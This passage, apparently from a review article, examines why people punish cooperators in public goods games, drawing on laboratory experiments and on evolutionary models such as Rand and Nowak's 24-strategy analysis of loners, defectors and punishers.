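Even so, the option to retaliate removed much of punishment's usual benefit to cooperation. In the last of ten rounds, members of the fixed groups contributed an average of 2.7 out of 20 tokens. The average was 12.5 in three comparison groups, whose members could punish but not retaliate. Participants imposed fewer fines when the target could retaliate, even though there was more free-riding to punish. Fines were also less effective, as only 30 per cent of punished members in the fixed groups then raised their contributions, compared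 with 89 per cent in an earlier experiment by Fehr and Gächter without counter-punishment.

These results show how revenge harms cooperation, but not what people were thinking when they took it. In *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, Kamei and Tabero (2025) had 120 students in York play the same kind of game in teams of three, with each team acting as a single player. Teammates discussed each decision in a text chat for a minute before making it. Two coders then sorted the conversations by the reasons teammates gave.

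The only reason that reliably predicted whether teams retaliated was emotional, such as anger at the team that had punished them. Kamei and Tabero could have missed a strategic reason, since they kept only the categories on which their coders agreed reasonably well. Those who retaliated also made little distinction between deserved and undeserved fines. Across teams and individual players, those who had fined a below-average contributor lost an average of 1.9 points to retaliation, and those who had fined anyone else lost 2.6, but the difference was not significant.

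### Rivalry over relative payoff

People may also punish cooperators to get ahead of them. In *Homo homini lupus*, a review of the experiments, Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013) argue that antisocial punishment is a form of aggression driven by competition for status. A punisher usually spends 1 token to take 3 from the target, and so gains 2 tokens relative to the target.

The punisher also falls 1 token further behind everyone else, however. Relative to the average of the other n − 1 members of the group, one fine changes the punisher's position by

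$$\frac{\beta}{n-1} - \gamma,$$

which in a group of four at the usual rates is 3/3 − 1 = 0. Punishment therefore helps someone who wants to beat one particular person, but not someone who wants to beat the average of the group.

A person who punishes only to get ahead of the target should stop when a fine costs the punisher as much as it costs the target. Sylwester and colleagues describe three experiments that varied the price, with conflicting results. Among Swiss participants, antisocial punishment disappeared at equal cost. Dutch speakers in another experiment continued to punish members who were more cooperative, both at equal cost and when they had to pay three times what the target lost. The share of punishment that went to these members fell from 28 per cent at the lowest price to about 20 per cent at equal cost and 13 per cent at the highest price. In the United States, free-riders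 who punished cooperators did not respond to the price.

Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, tried to infer people's motives for punishing from their choices across six games. The 2,010 participants came from representative samples of Britain and the United States. In most of the games, another player either stole 20 pence from the participant or did nothing, and the participant could pay 10 pence to make that player lose 30. In one game, paying 10 pence made the other player lose only 10, so punishing could not improve the participant's relative position.

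Participants punished harmless players about as often in that game as in the others, so rivalry was not the whole explanation. Only six people made exactly the choices expected of someone who punished purely to gain or extend a lead. Nobody punished only harmless players across all six games. Claessens and colleagues conclude that antisocial punishment may have no single motive. However, the targets in these games had only refrained from stealing, and they may provoke less rivalry than people who are conspicuously generous.

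### Too little thought

Some people may punish cooperators because they aren't thinking carefully. In *The Impact of Cognitive Load on Cooperation and Antisocial Punishment*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) had students in Nanjing memorise a three- or eight-digit number before a public goods game and offered them 20 yuan for recalling it afterwards. The students played ten rounds in pairs, with a new partner each time, and about half of them could punish.

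In one experiment, students had to remember either three or eight digits. Those with eight digits punished more often when the other person had given at least as much as they had, in an average of 2.6 rounds compared with 1.0 for those with three. When the other person had given less, the averages were 1.9 and 1.5, which was not a significant difference. Zhao and colleagues argue that the memory task left students with too little attention to weigh the costs and benefits of a fine.

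The figures fit better if distracted students sometimes ignored what their partner had given and leaned towards punishing than if they sometimes chose at random. Students punished about three quarters of the free-riders they met in both conditions (76 per cent with three digits and 73 per cent with eight). Their punishment of equal or higher contributors, calculated from these rates, rose from about 12 to 35 per cent of opportunities. To produce that rise by coin toss, distracted students would have had to toss a coin in about 60 per cent of rounds, and their punishment of free-riders would then have dropped to about 60 per cent, below the 73 per cent observed.

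The same rates imply that the two partners gave equal amounts in roughly half of the pairings. Many of the fines that Zhao and colleagues count as antisocial may therefore have fallen on partners who gave the same amount as the punisher, which was sometimes little or nothing. Zhao and colleagues also found that students with the long number who recalled three digits or fewer punished less, as one would expect if the memory task was the cause. But this comparison is very weak evidence, because only about seven students did that badly and half of all students given the long number had no option to punish.

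Claessens and colleagues found another link between antisocial punishment and carelessness. Participants who said they had made decisions at random also tended to say they had meant to punish people who did no harm (a correlation of 0.58). A careless respondent might agree with both statements without meaning either.

### Punishing for pay

People will also punish cooperators for money. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, used a game in which one player received $20 and either kept it all or split it equally with a second player. A third player, who had no stake in the division, could take $5 or $10 from the first. In some conditions, the third player earned a small bonus for doing so.

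In an experiment with 668 participants, some punishers earned 5 cents each time they took money from another player. They punished 23 per cent of players who had shared, compared with 8 per cent among punishers who earned no bonus. Punishment of players who had kept everything was also higher with the bonus, at 72 per cent compared with 51 per cent. The punishers had lost nothing and had nobody to outdo, so revenge and rivalry cannot easily explain the increase.

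Players shared less often with paid punishers, and the drop began before any of those punishers had acted. Worse incentives don't explain it. At the rates above and with a $10 fine, sharing instead of keeping everything cost a player an average of about $5.10 with a paid punisher and $5.70 with an unpaid one, though players could not know this in advance. Alam and Rai argue that payment obscures what a fine means. A player who suspects that the punisher is after money can't count on sharing to prevent a fine, or take a fine as a sign that others disapprove of selfishness.

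In another experiment, 994 people faced a simulated punisher who always fined those who kept everything and never those who shared. Sharing became more common over eight rounds, but the gap between the paid and unpaid conditions did not close. In a further experiment, some of the 1,011 participants learned at the start that the punisher could fine them only if they kept everything. Ruling out antisocial punishment made people more willing to share, particularly when the punisher was paid. The rule removed the risk of a fine for sharing, but players also learned from it what punishment was for, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Either way, the possibility of antisocial punishment can discourage cooperation even when nobody carries it out.

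### When punishing a cooperator may help

*The social benefits of "anti-social" punishment* argues that punishing cooperators can help to sustain cooperation when conditional cooperators, who contribute only if others do, punish people who cooperate whatever happens. One possible reason is that defectors reliably benefit from unconditional cooperators, so a fine that led these cooperators to withhold help from defectors would make defection less rewarding. Hauert and colleagues' punishers also fined cooperators for failing to punish, which served a similar purpose.

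A fine that experimenters count as antisocial may also be an attempt to raise contributions. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* describes cases where the lowest contributor fined the second lowest, apparently to make that person give more. The target doesn't know who imposed the fine and may take it for a deserved rebuke from a high contributor. Sylwester and colleagues note that, in Herrmann and colleagues' regressions, people punished antisocially contributed significantly less afterwards in only four of the sixteen pools.

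These arguments show that a particular fine can be wrongly labelled "antisocial". They do not overturn the general pattern, since groups with more antisocial punishment contributed less even within the same city. To tell whether a punisher is a conditional cooperator, an experimenter would need to know how that person responds to other people's contributions, as well as whom they fined.

### Which motives could evolution favour?

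Selection can favour a motive only if acting on it leaves the punisher better off than others, at least on average. Competition for partners meets this condition most clearly, because the player whom the observer chooses can earn more. Payment for punishing also meets it. Revenge might meet it outside the laboratory. Nikiforakis's participants imposed fewer fines when their targets could hit back, so a person known to retaliate should be fined less. The participants could not build such a reputation, because their identifying numbers changed every round. Reputation could therefore help explain why people are disposed to take revenge, but it could not have made revenge profitable in the experiment.

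Whether punishing out of rivalry benefits the punisher depends on whom the punisher is competing with. At the usual rates, a fine in a group of four lowers the punisher's payoff and the group's average by the same amount. In a population of 100, it lowers the average of the other 99 by only 1/99 of the target's loss, so the punisher gains on them only if the target loses more than 99 times what the fine costs the punisher. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* also covers simulations in which groups competed with one another and periodically re-formed. Antisocial punishment evolved in them only when punishing brought the punisher a small net gain, which might be social status.

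Frustration, distraction and random choice can lead people to punish cooperators even when they gain nothing by it. Mutation produces such punishers in the models in much the same way, although a mutant keeps its new strategy until it next changes, while a distracted person may punish a cooperator only once. Such slips are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the types that Bruhin and colleagues found were more stable over the ten rounds than would be expected by chance. But a stable habit doesn't necessarily raise the punisher's payoff, and an experiment of ten or fifteen rounds is too short to show whether the habit would spread or die out.

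## How can selection favour punishing cooperators when mutations are rare?

Evolutionary models can show whether punishing cooperators spreads or dies out over far longer periods than a laboratory session can cover. The easiest case to calculate is the rare-mutation limit, in which the population nearly always consists of one strategy and never of more than two. A strategy's success then depends on how easily it replaces other strategies and how well it resists being replaced. Punishing cooperators can make it harder for a strategy to take over, but it can also make the strategy very hard to replace.

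### The cycle without punishment

Without punishment, the optional game runs in a cycle: defectors displace cooperators, loners displace defectors, and cooperators displace loners. The formula for the fixation probability ρ shows how likely each step is. In the standard example (N = 100, n = 5, r = 3, c = 1 and σ = 1), a defector in a population of cooperators earns more than they do by

$$d = c\left[1 - \frac{r}{n}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}\right] \approx 0.424.$$

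This lead stays the same however many defectors there are. With a fitness of e^π, every ratio in the formula equals e^(−0.424), and the sum becomes a geometric series that gives

$$\rho \approx 1 - e^{-0.424} \approx 0.35.$$

A single defector therefore has a 35 per cent chance of taking over, compared with 1 per cent under neutral drift. A loner among defectors earns 1 while they earn nothing, so its chance is 1 − e^(−1), or 63 per cent. A cooperator among loners has a 13 per cent chance, because it earns only the loner's payoff until it shares a group with another cooperator.

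The less likely an invader is to take over, the longer a uniform population lasts, so the time spent in each state is proportional to 1/ρ. This value is 2.9 for cooperators, 1.6 for defectors and 7.5 for loners, so the population spends 24, 13 and 63 per cent of its time in these states respectively. Rand and Nowak's diagram of the cycle gives lower chances of takeover (26, 39 and 12 per cent for the three steps), which match the formula with an extra 1 in its denominator, but this difference does not affect the argument.

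### How pro-social punishers break the cycle

Fowler (2005), in *Altruistic punishment and the origin of cooperation*, argued that punishers could end this cycle. His model has an infinite population and a fourth type that contributes and fines defectors and, more lightly, contributors who do not punish. He found that a population made up entirely of these punishers was the only one that no small group of newcomers could invade.

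Fowler's model assumes that a single contributor can produce the public good alone. It also lets punishers fine a contributor for failing to punish when nobody could have noticed the failure, because there are no defectors. Hauert and colleagues objected to both assumptions. With these corrected, the infinite-population model gives no clear prediction, so they turned to a finite population, in which chance plays a part.

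Their model has the four strategies of the restricted optional set, but its fitness is linear, so the chances of takeover differ from those above. A defector has an 8 per cent chance of taking over from cooperators, and a loner has a 25 per cent chance against defectors. Cooperators and punishers have the same 7 per cent chance against loners, because there are no defectors for the punisher to fine. Cooperators and punishers replace each other only by drift, with a 1 per cent chance in either direction.

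In the long run, the population must enter each state as often as it leaves it. If x is the share of time in a state, with P for punishers, then

$$0.08\,x_C = 0.25\,x_D, \qquad 0.25\,x_D = 0.14\,x_L, \qquad 0.07\,x_L + 0.01\,x_C = 0.01\,x_P.$$

Setting x_C to 1 gives 0.32 for defectors, 0.57 for loners and 5 for punishers. Punishers therefore hold the population about 73 per cent of the time. Hauert and colleagues report 72 per cent, with 14 per cent for cooperators, 9 for loners and 5 for defectors. (The small differences come from rounding.)

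Punishers persist for a long time because only drift can remove them. Non-punishing cooperators eventually drift in, defectors replace them, and loners replace the defectors, which gives punishers another opportunity. Hauert and colleagues call the loner state "an evolutionary junction", because from there the population can either repeat the cycle or enter a long period of punishment.

This seemed to explain how costly punishment gets started. According to Scientific American's *The Roots of Punishment*, the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Sarah Mathew wrote that the study "provides the first cogent mechanism that can jump-start the evolution of punishment". But only cooperators could punish in the model, so loners could not use punishment to resist cooperators, and defectors could not use it to resist loners.

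### Opening punishment to everyone

Rand and Nowak removed this restriction. Their calculation works like the one above, but with M = 24 strategies instead of four. When a mutant appears in a population using strategy i, it has strategy j with probability 1/(M − 1), and it then takes over with probability ρ_ij. The chance of moving from i to j is therefore

$$T_{ij} = \frac{\rho_{ij}}{M-1} \quad (i \neq j), \qquad T_{ii} = 1 - \sum_{j \neq i} T_{ij}.$$

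These numbers form a matrix of transitions between uniform populations. Its stationary distribution is the set of long-run shares s that satisfies

$$s_j = \sum_i s_i\, T_{ij}.$$

These shares do not depend on the starting population. They describe how much time the population spends with each strategy, so a frequency of 20 per cent means that the population spends 20 per cent of its time with that strategy, not that 20 players in every 100 hold it at once.

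Rand and Nowak repeated the calculation for 100,000 randomly chosen sets of parameters, keeping N = 100, n = 5 and c = 1. The multiplier r ranged from 1 to 5, the loner's payoff σ from 0 to its upper limit of (r − 1)c, the cost of fining γ from 0 to 5, and the fine β from one to five times γ. The table gives the averages.

| Strategies allowed | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners |
|---|---|---|---|
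| No punishment | 33.7% | 18.4% | 47.9% |
| Restricted set | 86.8% | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Full set | 33.6% | 29.6% | 36.8% |

Restricted punishment raised cooperation from 34 to 87 per cent, and allowing the full set of punishment strategies lowered it to 34 again. With the full set, the population consisted of cooperators less than half of the time in over 98 per cent of the parameter sets. Two other ways of drawing the parameters gave very similar results.

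Without punishment, defectors displace cooperators, loners displace defectors, and cooperators displace loners. In the next table, a type's "invader" is the type that displaces it in this cycle, and its "victim" is the type it displaces. The table lists individual strategies but leaves out the 12 that punish their own kind, which were practically absent.

| Type | Punishes nobody | Punishes its invader | Punishes its victim | Punishes both |
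|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 2.6% | 21.3% (C-NPN) | 1.1% (C-NNP) | 8.6% (C-NPP) |
| Defector | 1.5% | 20.0% (D-NNP) | 0.6% (D-PNN) | 7.5% (D-PNP) |
| Loner | 3.6% | 21.8% (L-PNN) | 1.7% (L-NPN) | 9.6% (L-PPN) |

The most common strategy of each type punishes only the type that invades it, and the population uses one of these three strategies 63 per cent of the time. Cooperators use pro-social punishment to defend against defectors, while loners use antisocial punishment to defend against cooperators. Rand and Nowak found that 39.6 per cent of the time the population used a strategy that punishes cooperators, compared with 41.3 per cent for strategies that punish defectors and 37.2 per cent for strategies that punish loners.

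A strategy does less well if it also punishes the strategy it invades, because punishing lowers its payoff while it is spreading. A C-NPP player who enters a population of loners must fine four of them in every group, which lowers its payoff by 1.2 in the standard example. Hauert and colleagues had already found this effect in their smaller model. When punishers also fined loners, a punisher's chance of taking over a loner population fell from 7 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and punishers held the population only 40 per cent of the time.

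Antisocial punishment is only one reason why cooperation falls with the full set of strategies. D-NNP players never fine cooperators, but they prevent loners from spreading and so block the path from defection back to cooperation. García and Traulsen concluded in 2025 that the collapse occurs only if participants can punish loners.

### One punisher and four punishers

A strategy that punishes cooperators is strong only when it is common. With γ = 0.3 and β = 1, a lone antisocial defector in a group with four cooperators reduces its own payoff lead over them from 1 to 0.8 by punishing them.

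Now suppose four antisocial defectors meet one cooperator. The cooperator's contribution of 1 grows to 3, and each of the five players receives 0.6. Each defector pays 0.3 to fine the cooperator and ends with 0.3. The cooperator contributes 1 and loses 4 in fines, so it ends with −4.4. Punishment therefore raises each defector's lead over the cooperator from 1 to 4.7.

With k punishers and n − k cooperators in the group, punishment changes the lead by

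$$k\beta - (n-k)\gamma,$$

which is positive when punishers make up more than γ/(β + γ) of the group. That is 23 per cent in this example, so two punishers out of five are enough.

The same thing happens in a population of 100. A single D-PNN player among C-NNN players has about a 0.04 per cent chance of taking over, far below the 1 per cent expected from drift, although a defector who punishes nobody has a 35 per cent chance. The antisocial defectors earn less than the cooperators until there are about 15 of them, so selection works against them at first and they would have to reach that number by chance.

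A lone cooperator entering a population of L-PNN players meets four loners in every group. It receives σ = 1 because there is nobody to play with and loses 4 in fines, which leaves it with a payoff of −3. Each loner meets the cooperator so rarely that the loner's average payoff only falls from 1 to 0.988. The cooperator has practically no chance of taking over, compared with a 13 per cent chance against loners who do not punish.

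In Rand and Nowak's payoff equations, loners fine this cooperator for its strategy, even though no public goods game has taken place and it has contributed nothing. This assumption is odd for a model of punishing contributors, but the result does not depend on it. If loners fined cooperators only when a game took place, two cooperators in a group with three loners would each gain 1 by playing together and lose 3 in fines.

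Antisocial punishment makes much less difference to defectors, because a lone cooperator among them will almost certainly fail even if it isn't punished.

### How the punishers become common

If punishing cooperators is a disadvantage at first, a population of punishers must arise without much actual punishment. Rare mutation makes this possible. In a population without cooperators, L-PNN earns the same as L-NNN, and D-PNN the same as D-NNN. A mutant who would punish cooperators therefore has a 1 per cent chance of spreading through a population of its own type by neutral drift, and the whole population may be ready to punish when the next cooperator appears.

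Loners that punish cooperators can spread by an even quicker route. A loner that enters a population of defectors who do not punish loners has a 63 per cent chance of taking over. The chance is the same for L-PNN as for L-NNN because there are no cooperators to punish. Selection favours the loner because it stays out of a worthless game. Its readiness to punish cooperators does not reduce its payoff, so it spreads along with the habit of staying out.

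Loners that punish cooperators (L-PNN) then last about ten times as long as loners that punish no one (L-NNN). In a population of L-NNN, a C-NNN or C-NPN mutant has a 13 per cent chance of taking over, and another strategy replaces L-NNN after an average of about 77 mutants. Only another loner strategy can replace L-PNN, and only by drift, which takes an average of about 770 mutants. Cooperators can then return only if the new strategy does not punish them.

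Frequent mutation would disturb this sequence. Cooperators might appear while a population of loners still contained both punishers and non-punishers, and punishing the cooperators would then leave the punishers with a lower payoff than the non-punishers. When mutations are rare, the two kinds of loner compete only when there are no cooperators, so the punishers never have this disadvantage.

The calculation also explains why the full set gives each type about a third of the time. In the standard example, if we ignore a few transitions that hardly matter, the time spent with each type is proportional to

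$$\frac{N}{4} + \frac{1}{\rho},$$

where ρ is again the chance that its usual invader takes over from non-punishers. The second term is the same as in the cycle without punishment. The first comes from waiting for drift to remove the players who keep the invader out. It equals 25 for every type, because drift is equally slow for all of them, and adding it to the earlier values gives 27.9 for cooperators, 26.6 for defectors and 32.5 for loners. The shares are 32, 31 and 37 per cent.

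It is partly a coincidence that Rand and Nowak found an average of 34 per cent cooperation both without punishment and with the full set. The figure without punishment averages very different outcomes, whereas outcomes with the full set cluster around a third because waiting for drift takes up most of the time. In the standard example, the full set raises cooperation slightly, from 24 to 32 per cent, while the restricted set would raise it to about 91 per cent.

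### Returns and fines

Rand and Nowak took 10,000 random parameter sets, raised each payoff parameter slightly and recorded the change in the ratio of cooperation to antisocial punishment. The multiplier r had the largest effect in a large majority of sets. The loner's payoff and the cost of fining had little effect over the range tested.

A higher r helps cooperators against both defectors and loners. It shrinks the defectors' lead d from 0.42 at r = 3 to 0.04 at r = 5, and it widens the gap between what cooperators earn together and what loners earn. Cooperators then last longer against defectors and return sooner after a period of loners.

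More surprisingly, high cooperation was associated with weak fines (low β). The parameter sets with more than 65 per cent cooperation had an average β of 0.11, compared with 7.45 across all sets. When fines are strong, every type can keep its invader out, and the N/4 term moves all three shares towards a third. When fines are very weak, punishment protects no type and the game returns to the original cycle, in which cooperators can hold the population for most of the time if r is high.

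However, weak fines help cooperators only if the public good is productive enough. Lowering β greatly increased cooperation relative to antisocial punishment when r was above 4, but greatly reduced it when r was below 2. Weak fines have these effects because they remove the protection that keeps every type near a third of the population.

Laboratory results seem to contradict this, because people contribute more when each token spent on punishment takes more from the target. Rand and Nowak reanalysed two experiments that varied this rate and found no significant difference in first-round contributions, with the increase appearing only after several rounds. They argue that first-round contributions reflect intuitions from everyday life, which the model aims to explain, while the later rise reflects learning within the experiment.

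This defence is reasonable, but it leaves the prediction about β without a direct test. Rand and Nowak cite violent crime as evidence from everyday life, since legal scholars regard much of it as private punishment for a grievance. Societies with more trust and cooperation have less violent crime, as the model would predict if violence corresponds to a high β. But these societies also have better courts and police, which could explain both the trust and the low violence.

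### The link between cooperation and antisocial punishment

Rand and Nowak also found that parameter sets with more cooperation had less antisocial punishment. Across 5,000 random sets, the best-fitting line was

$$f_C = 0.9 - 1.43\,f_{AP},$$

where f_C is the frequency of cooperators and f_AP the frequency of strategies that punish cooperators.

Some of this relationship is unavoidable. Once selection has removed the cooperators who punish other cooperators, the two frequencies describe separate groups of strategies, so they cannot add up to more than 1. Rand and Nowak checked how much this limit explained by drawing random points that satisfied it. The line through those points was f_C = 0.5 − 0.5 f_AP, which is much flatter, so the limit accounts for only part of the relationship's slope.

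Antisocial punishment matters most in a population that cooperators could otherwise take over. Cooperation is rare and punishers of cooperators are common when conditions allow loners to keep cooperators out. When punishment is weak and r is high, cooperators return quickly, and most of the strategies that hold the population are cooperative.

This agrees with the comparison of sixteen participant pools, in which contributions were lower where antisocial punishment was more common. Rand and Nowak's analysis of first-round behaviour in those pools also found two other patterns seen in the model. Pro-social and antisocial punishment were negatively related, and pools that contributed more without punishment also contributed more with it.

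These agreements support the model only modestly, because many other explanations also predict that people who dislike contributing will contribute less and punish contributors more. The model also counts strategies, whereas experimenters record only the fines people impose. A population of L-PNN players counts as entirely antisocial in the model even when there are no cooperators to fine. A population could therefore spend 40 per cent of its time with strategies that punish cooperators while almost no antisocial punishment occurs.

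The relationship also doesn't predict how one person will react when cooperation becomes more or less common during an experiment. Philippsen and colleagues found that defectors punished cooperators slightly less when cooperation was rare. That would be evidence against the idea that people punish cooperators more in direct response to scarcity, but players in Rand and Nowak's model have fixed strategies, and the model concerns which strategies would last in different environments over a very long time.

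### Which mutants can appear

The results also depend on the assumption that every strategy can mutate into every other with equal probability. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, show why this matters even when mutations are extremely rare. With only two strategies, A and B, the population spends more time with A if

$$\mu_{BA}\,\rho_{BA} > \mu_{AB}\,\rho_{AB},$$

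where μ_BA is the chance that a B player mutates into an A player, ρ_BA is the chance that a single A mutant takes over from B, and the terms on the right describe the opposite change. Any finite disadvantage in the game can be outweighed if mutations towards A are common enough relative to mutations towards B.

They then recalculated the 24-strategy game with mutations that change only one of the four letters. A D-NNN player, for example, can become C-NNN, L-NNN, D-PNN, D-NPN or D-NNP, but not L-PNN. Each strategy has five possible mutants instead of 23. Such mutations might be realistic if people experiment with small changes to what they already do, or if each part of the behaviour has its own genetic basis.

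C-NPN and L-PNN remained among the three most common strategies, but L-NNN, the loner who punishes nobody, replaced D-NNP as the third. One likely reason is that L-PNN can no longer arise directly from D-NNN. Loners who displace these defectors do not punish cooperators at first and can come to do so only by drift.

Cooperation with the restricted set is also sensitive to mutation. García and Traulsen modelled a version of the four-strategy game in which loners seldom switched to a participating strategy, either because participation requires several genetic changes or because people hesitate to take the risk. Loners could then outnumber all participants combined. The success of pro-social punishers in Hauert and colleagues' model therefore depends on loners trying the joint project often enough, as well as on who may punish whom.

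### In what sense does selection favour it?

If payoffs had no influence, each of the 24 strategies would hold the population 4.2 per cent of the time. L-PNN does so 21.8 per cent of the time, more than five times as often. L-PPN and D-PNP also exceed 4.2 per cent, but the other nine strategies that punish cooperators fall below it. Selection therefore favours antisocial punishment only in particular combinations with other behaviour.

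Together, the strategies that punish cooperators account for 39.6 per cent of the time, less than the 50 per cent expected without selection. Much of the shortfall comes from strategies that punish their own kind, which selection almost eliminates. Only four of the 12 strategies that don't punish their own kind punish cooperators, so counting just those 12 lowers the benchmark to 33 per cent. Whether selection favours antisocial punishment as a whole therefore depends on which strategies we count.

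D-PNP's high frequency can also be misleading. This strategy does well because it punishes loners, which stops them from displacing defectors. Punishing cooperators gives it no comparable benefit, and D-NNP, which punishes only loners, is more than twice as common. Antisocial punishment persists here alongside a useful trait, so its total frequency alone might wrongly suggest that selection favoured it for its own sake.

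L-PNN earns the same as L-NNN when there are no cooperators and less when there are. It is still more common because cooperators cannot easily replace it once everyone has adopted it. Selection favours it in the sense that populations of punishers last longer than populations of non-punishers, even though punishing does not benefit the individual punisher.

### Punishment as self-protection

Rand and Nowak conclude that punishment is mainly a self-interested way to fend off potential competitors. In their view, it has no special connection with cooperation, since each type can use it to preserve its position. They also compare it to in-group bias, because the most successful strategies punish only players who behave differently.

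When loners can also punish, they can preserve a population in which everyone earns 1, even though everyone would earn 2 if cooperators took over. This contradicts a conclusion Fowler drew from his model, in which only contributors could punish. Earlier theorists had argued that punishment could stabilise almost any behaviour, including behaviour that makes everyone poorer. Fowler thought optional participation removed this possibility, because punishers could take over only if they earned more than loners.

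*How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) gives a political example of what such a loner might represent. It models a public that does not defend democratic institutions and penalises those who do, and treats L-PNN as the closest precedent. Such people stay out of the joint effort but remain in the society where it takes place, so they can still affect those who contribute.

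However, L-PNN protects its share of the population, not the loners' income of 1, since cooperators take nothing from them. Calling this protection makes sense if strategies spread by reproduction, because the descendants of loners and cooperators compete for a limited number of places. If strategies spread by imitation, a loner who sees cooperators earning 2 could join them. Punishment then prevents people from copying a strategy that would have made them better off.

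"Self-interested" also describes the loners as a group better than it describes any single loner. When a cooperator appears among 99 loners, each punisher gives up a little payoff to keep it from spreading, and a loner who left the punishing to others would keep that payoff. This is the second-order free-rider problem with loners in place of cooperators. L-PNN avoids harm from it in the rare-mutation limit only because punishing and non-punishing loners never face a cooperator together.

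Rand and Nowak doubt that the idea of a second-order free-rider suits their model. They argue that refraining from punishment is the cooperative choice, because everyone would benefit from agreeing to give it up, but anyone who punished in a world without punishment would gain an advantage. In the standard example, the population does earn slightly more without punishment, with an average payoff of about 1.11 compared with 1.02 under the full set of strategies. The difference arises mainly because defectors who punish loners stay in place longer, and defectors earn nothing. The cost of fines explains hardly any of it, since uniform populations seldom contain anyone to punish.

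## Are the punishers of cooperators free-riders or people who opt out?

In Rand and Nowak's model with 24 strategies, the punishers of cooperators are mostly loners, the players who opt out. Loners willing to punish cooperators dominated the population 31.4 per cent of the time and defectors willing to do so 8.1 per cent, so loners account for about four fifths of the model's antisocial punishment. Experimenters usually attribute the behaviour to free-riders, but most of their games are compulsory, so participants who would rather have stayed out cannot show it.

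Punishment by loners does far more to keep cooperators out than punishment by defectors, because cooperators can hardly ever displace defectors even without punishment.

### Leaving the loners alone

In *Leaving the loners alone*, García and Traulsen (2012) objected to giving loners any part in punishment. Under their rule, loners neither punish nor are punished, because someone who stays out of the game can't see who contributed. This rule produces the set of nine strategies, in which L-NNN is the only loner.

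Cooperation then recovers, provided that mutations are rare. In the standard example, it happens as follows.

1. When everyone defects, loners can take over. With the full set, D-NNP players could have kept them out by fining them, but the rule forbids that. Defectors who punish cooperators are no obstacle, because a loner isn't a cooperator.
2. When everyone is a loner, cooperators and pro-social punishers can take over, because L-PNN no longer exists to stop them.
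3. From then on, the population behaves as it does with the restricted set. Pro-social punishers hold it for long periods, until drift lets ordinary defectors back in and the cycle starts again.

Cooperators hold the population about 91 per cent of the time, the same as with the restricted set of four strategies. Defectors who punish cooperators hold it less than 0.1 per cent of the time. They hardly ever displace cooperators. They can replace other defectors by drift, but loners usually take over first. García and Traulsen (2025) varied population and group size and found that the sets of four and nine strategies produced the same amount of cooperation when selection was strong.

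The rule combines two restrictions, which the next table separates. The table gives the time that cooperators hold the population in the standard example, calculated as before.

| Can loners punish? | Can others punish loners? | Time with cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 91% |
| Yes | No | 63% |
| No | Yes | 47% |
| Yes | Yes | 32% |

García and Traulsen are right that cooperation collapses fully only when loners can be punished, and protecting loners from fines helps cooperation more than forbidding them to punish. But even when nobody can punish loners, punishment by loners lowers cooperation from 91 to 63 per cent, because L-PNN and L-PPN can still keep cooperators out for long periods.

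Antisocial defectors can do more harm when players pay into a shared fund for punishment instead of fining one another directly. García and Traulsen (2019) modelled such funds in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, again exempting loners. When players could not see which funds existed, allowing funds that punished cooperators lowered cooperation by about 6 percentage points. A defector who supported such a fund paid 0.7 however many cooperators it fined, which was less than the 1 it saved by not contributing to the public good. A lone antisocial defector could therefore still displace cooperators, which it can hardly ever do when it pays for each fine separately.

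Exempting loners from punishment can restore cooperation when mutation is rare, but Hauser and colleagues found that it does not when mutation is frequent.

### Punishing from outside

Rand and Nowak find that selection strongly favours loners who stay out of the joint project but then seek out and punish those who contributed. In their results, these loners (L-PNN) are about six times as common as loners who leave everyone alone (L-NNN). Rand and Nowak accept that this may seem strange, since one might expect loners to avoid other people.

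This shows only that punishing from outside would last if it were possible. The model also assumes that loners can find out who contributed at no cost. If L-PNN had to pay 0.05 for this information, a twentieth of the loner's income, the chance that a non-punishing loner takes over from it would rise from 1 per cent to about 5 per cent. The punishers would then lose the population about five times as quickly. L-PNN's advantage depends on it costing nothing while there are no cooperators, so even a small standing cost removes much of that advantage.

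Some outsiders can easily see who contributes. A worker who doesn't join a strike usually knows who did, and a citizen who takes no part in politics can still follow a dispute in the news. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game*, first posted in December 2025, models such a bystander. Players can defend democratic institutions, disrupt them, or spare the disruptors while penalising people who confront them. For example, when a leader packs a court with loyalists, voters might overlook it and then blame the opposition for the conflict that follows.

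Defenders beat disruptors when only those two strategies are present. But defending institutions always lowers a defender's payoff, so bystanders do better than defenders once disruptors are scarce. In one version of the model, disruptors then do better than bystanders, who don't punish them, and the three strategies replace one another in a cycle. In another version, bystanders and disruptors can coexist and may exclude defenders. In a finite population, however, a strategy can die out, and disruptors keep returning only if something reintroduces the lost strategies.

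The bystanders in the political model only partly resemble L-PNN players. A lone L-PNN player among cooperators does badly, while the model assumes that bystanders have an advantage over defenders. It also assumes that the people who excuse disruptors are largely the same people who penalise defenders. Surveys and experiments support each tendency separately, but nobody has directly tested whether the same people have both. The model shows what such bystanders could do to a democracy, but it isn't evidence that they exist.

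### The game without loners

Rand and Nowak also analysed the compulsory game, which has no loners and eight strategies. Averaged over 10,000 random parameter sets, the population consisted of D-NNN half of the time and D-PNN the other half. Each of the other strategies, including every kind of cooperator, appeared less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

Neutral drift would produce the same tie between the two kinds of defector. Selection is so strong here that cooperators can't become established even among defectors who don't punish, so punishing cooperators makes no difference. Half of the strategies in the set punish cooperators, so a result of one half gives no sign that selection favours antisocial punishment.

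Rand and Nowak then weakened selection by multiplying payoffs by a factor w below 1. At intermediate values, D-PNN, the defector who punishes cooperators, became the most common strategy, followed by C-NPN, the pro-social punisher. In the standard example, with w = 0.01, a non-punishing cooperator has a 0.8 per cent chance of taking over from defectors who don't punish, but only about a 0.2 per cent chance against defectors who punish cooperators. Under weak selection, cooperators can take over by chance, and antisocial punishment protects defectors by making this less likely.

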